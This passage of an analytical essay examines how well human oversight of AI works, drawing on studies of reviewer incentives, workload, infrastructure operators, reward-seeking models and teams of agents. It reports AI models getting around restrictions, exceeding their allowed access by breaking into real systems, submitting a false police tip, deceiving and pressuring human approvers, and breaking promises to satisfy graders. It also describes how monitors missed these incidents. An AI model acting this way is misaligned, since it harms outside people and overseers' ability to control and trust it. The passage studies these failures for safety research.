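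| Payment | AI advice accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed what people did but barely affected overall accuracy. Some participants chose to solve a photograph themselves but then gave the AI's answer to collect the money, most often when every photograph carried a bonus. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI, but participants completed fewer photographs. In a separate experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated AI output could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate, but their overall accuracy did not rise. A company that rewards its staff for overriding AI should therefore check whether the overrides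 are correct.

#### Workload and delay

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands measured refusals early and late in a session, which makes it a rare test of how workload builds up. A fuller test would also vary how many agents one person supervises. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that oversight gets worse when one operator must monitor several agents or vehicles under time pressure. Attackers could take advantage of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with approval requests.

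People can check an agent's work faster without checking it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Measuring only speed or confidence would have made the display look like a success.

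Some researchers replace the human reviewer with an AI model, which is much cheaper. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor may step in once before an agent does something irreversible. It loses marks both for missing a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. Lijo told an AI reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they actually were in the drafts it was checking. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than it did when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none. Both designs would be worth repeating with people, but the results so far describe only AI reviewers.

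Developers also need such evidence for their own safety arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that Google DeepMind asserted, but did not demonstrate, that human oversight was effective.

### The same mismatch in critical infrastructure

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from published work rather than interviews. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), they analysed 226 documents on advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance, and described five gaps between what researchers tend to assume and what operators face. Their review concerns research on AI security, such as defences against tampering with a model's training data, more than alignment research.

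| Gap | Researchers tend to assume | Operators face | Closest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Controlled tests | Slow human approval and escalation | Authority |
| Visibility | Data and models they can inspect | Components that vendors control | Access |
| Scope | One system with clear boundaries | Failures that spread through shared software and data | None |
| Oversight | A human nominally in charge | A need for real power to override the system or fall back safely | Authority |
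| Capacity | Mature skills, tools and procedures | Skills and procedures they still have to develop | Attention and judgement |

The scope gap does not correspond to any of the six assumptions, which concern one overseer and one system. If several power companies use the same model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once, and an overseer at one company would see only part of the problem.

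Thapa and colleagues also treat delay as a central measure. They argue that operators should count the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, including the time to confirm the alert, get a decision approved and act on it. Suppose a monitor takes 1 minute to raise an alarm, an operator takes 10 to confirm it, a manager with authority to act takes 20 to respond, and shutting the system down takes 5. Of those 36 minutes, giving the operator authority to act would save 20, while doubling the monitor's speed would save 30 seconds.

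The review supports the interviews but does not prove how common these problems are. Thapa and colleagues coded the documents against 50 questions built around their own framework, so the gaps they found partly reflect what they looked for. The evidence was also uneven, with 157 sources on new capabilities for attack and defence but only 40 on who has effective control and 35 on whether organisations can respond.

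## Whether these accounts bear on threats from more capable AI

An alignment researcher could accept everything the nurses, bankers and developers reported and still think it irrelevant. Most of these interviewees oversaw tools that were merely unreliable, whereas much alignment research prepares for AI that is more capable than its overseers and may work against them. Some versions of this objection are much stronger than others.

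### Systems that practitioners have not met

Interviewees can describe only the AI they have used. A radiologist who uses a tool that circles nodules learns little from it about a system that can plan its way around a restriction. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues that theories of future failures also need checking against real cases. It compares three problems from an influential 2016 list of AI safety problems with actual deployments.

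One case is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car neither braked nor warned the driver. The system had what theorists call safe interruptibility, meaning the driver could have overridden it, but the driver did nothing. Another case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journals. When a new drug led doctors to revise the guidelines for lung cancer, Watson's predictions did not change. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project ended.

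Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely blame such failures on a technical malfunction alone. They overstate this for the Uber crash in Tempe by giving the company's safety culture as the official cause, when the NTSB listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. The paper cites nothing later than 2020, when companies had not yet deployed agents built on language models. It shows that a theory can miss how accidents happen, but not that more capable AI will fail in the same ways. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

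Alignment researchers can answer that they don't have to wait for accidents because they can stage them. Anthropic describes experiments meant to turn abstract threat models into concrete examples, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures. A staged case shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in real use.

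*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a different reason to study present-day workplaces. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that safety-critical fields adopt technology decades after it becomes capable because institutions and regulators move slowly. If so, hospitals and banks will still have roughly their present staffing and rules when much stronger models exist. The cases in earlier sections give this mixed support. Some healthcare organisations kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the second came out, but clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya took up a language model within months.

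In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the blogger oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. But oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, which matters here because overseeing AI is a job.

However, slow adoption does not protect the companies that build AI. They can use a new model before any hospital does, so their own staff oversee the most capable systems. The interview studies contain little about these staff, and the most alarming recent incidents happened while they or outside testers were supervising.

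### What nobody noticed

People cannot report deception they failed to notice. Suppose an AI system deceives its overseers 20 times, and each deception has a 2% chance of being noticed. The chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so an interviewer would most likely hear of no deception.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account of a real killing. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found it in the site's records, marked as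 spam. Interviews with Philadelphia detectives about AI in September would therefore not have revealed the incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
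- using URL shorteners to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic believes the cases it has found so far have had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

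Practitioners sometimes notice persistence, as did the developer whose coding agent carried on after several refusals, but more serious cases have come from tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In a CNN report on UK AISI's findings, Liu and Gold describe models deceiving real people and pressuring a human approver. A developer who has spent months skimming routine permission requests has had little practice resisting such pressure.

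This evidence supports both the objection that interviews can miss dangerous behaviour and what the interviewees said about attention. The false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks because nobody had looked at that part of the logs, and there was no known attempt to hide it.

### Asking the model why it did it

Researchers who study models face a similar problem with self-reports. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, after finding three of the incidents, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this largely on reasoning traces in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

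Anthropic then tested the explanation by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, editing the evidence it saw, and watching whether its actions changed. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote. Similarly, the video from the car in Tempe was better evidence of what the operator had been doing than her own account.

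Even so, Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The models carried out their assigned tasks recklessly. This behavior is far less than the scheming described in some threat models, but more than an ordinary software fault.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

The way developers train models places a more basic limit on what overseers can report. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, these two kinds of model behave identically. Even an attentive, expert overseer could work with one for years without being able to tell which kind it was.

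*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows its developers. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers should break the promise less often when it believes they prefer honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

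| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The versions came from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without the safety training that a released model receives, so the figures do not describe a product that anyone used. The later version also broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The same general trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices.

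Interviews with users could not have produced this result, but they can help predict what such a model would do at work. Højmark and colleagues warn that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. The developers who work with coding agents have said that work looks correct to them when the tests pass, the plan is sensible and the summary is tidy. A model trained on approval from people who check this way could learn to supply all three without doing the job properly.

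### Are mistakes somebody else's job?

Google DeepMind's plan leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, and other developers limit their scope in similar ways. Anthropic's pilot risk report on its models from summer 2025 covered only sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out harm in which people play the central role, as well as lesser misalignment such as flattering the user. A defender would say that every field divides its work, and that researchers who study one problem are not neglecting the others.

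This is a good defence of any single paper, so the interviews do not show that alignment researchers have made an error. It is a weaker defence of the overall division of labour, because it requires somebody to do the other half of the work, and many of the deployers in these studies were not doing it. For example, most of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed were not monitoring their AI.

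The division also breaks down when a mistake and misalignment combine. Anthropic believes that the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration was a human mistake of the kind safety engineers deal with, while the models' willingness to exploit it was an alignment failure. A team that studied only the model or only the network would have missed one of the two causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these led to outside systems being compromised.

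### A team of agents with nobody responsible for safety

Dividing the work can cause the same trouble among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager split it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another.

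The instructions contained two incompatible goals. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis. Even perfect software could have caught only half the cases within the budget. The experiment measured which goal the software failed to meet.

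Software built by teams of agents generally missed more patients than software built by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing one agent alone.

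Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists described this in the 1960s among bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. The researchers calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team disappeared when they accounted for those three behaviours.

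| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Portion explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |

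The safety lead was a coding agent with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Regulators require a similar combination of responsibility and authority for bank validators, who must have the standing to get a model changed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

The results call for caution because another language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, noticed or fixed anything, and the study covered only Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on the recommender task. The safety score did not penalise unnecessary treatment, so software that treated everybody would have scored perfectly. Still, knowledge of human organisations suggested what to look for in AI, and an experiment then tested it by changing who was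 in charge, which interviewers can rarely do in a hospital.

### Poor checking as a starting point

Research on scalable oversight assumes that people cannot properly check everything an AI system does. In the 2016 list that Raji and Dobbe examined, the term covers cases where evaluation takes too many resources to do often. An alignment researcher could therefore cite every hurried radiologist and tired developer in these studies as evidence for the programme.

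This is largely right for judgement, but there is disagreement about the remedy. Scalable-oversight researchers mostly try to help people judge better, but many people in the interviews needed something else. A Duke nurse who correctly recognised a sick patient still had to get a busy doctor to come to the phone. In the invented example in the previous section, doubling the reviewer's time caught more errors than improving their judgement did.

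Having AI do the checking solves the time problem but can bring back the problem of judgement. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. New monitors that can block an action while it is happening caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that read reasoning traces afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. An overseer who relied on them would have been misled too.

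### How quickly the evidence ages

Interviews from 2025 describe models that companies have since replaced, so findings about how many steps an agent can take, or how often an AI scribe invents a symptom, may already be wrong. Experiments on models have the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues published in July 2026 but studied versions of o3, which was among the best models available in 2025. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

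Findings about people seem to last longer. The driver in Florida relied too much on Autopilot in 2016, and ten years later most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, although the technology had changed almost completely. Rules about who may order treatment or approve a loan also change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. An account of an overseer's workload or authority is therefore likely to stay useful after the AI system it mentions is no longer in use, unless the employer reorganises the job.

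### Which assumptions need experiments on models

The objections affect some of the six assumptions more than others. Each assumption has a part about people, which interviews and observation can test, and a part that depends on what the model does.

| Assumption | What interviews and observation can show | What needs experiments on models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether anyone has time to watch | Whether the system behaves differently when nobody is watching |
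| Judgement | What people check and what they skip | Whether the system's errors gather where people do not look |
| Authority | Who may stop the system, and what it costs them | Whether the system accepts a refusal or finds another route |
| Access | What the deployer is allowed to see | Whether the visible reasoning explains the action |
| Sameness | Whether staff learn about updates | Whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
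| Source of harm | Which failures people have met | Whether good behaviour depends on what the model thinks is rewarded |

A safety argument that relies on people stepping in fails if those people aren't paying attention or lack the authority to act, however capable or well-behaved the model is. Such failures matter more with more capable AI, because there is more to halt. The interviews are much weaker evidence about the source of harm. Practitioners' silence about AI systems with aims of their own should hardly change anyone's estimate of that danger, and evidence like that of Højmark and colleagues should count for much more.

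Judging whether these accounts bear on more capable AI requires evidence about models and reviewers together. Researchers could take a model trained to satisfy its grader and an ordinary model of similar ability, have working reviewers check the output of both under their usual time pressure, and count how much faulty work the reviewers approve from each. If they approved faulty work from the first model more often, their shortcuts would be part of the alignment problem.
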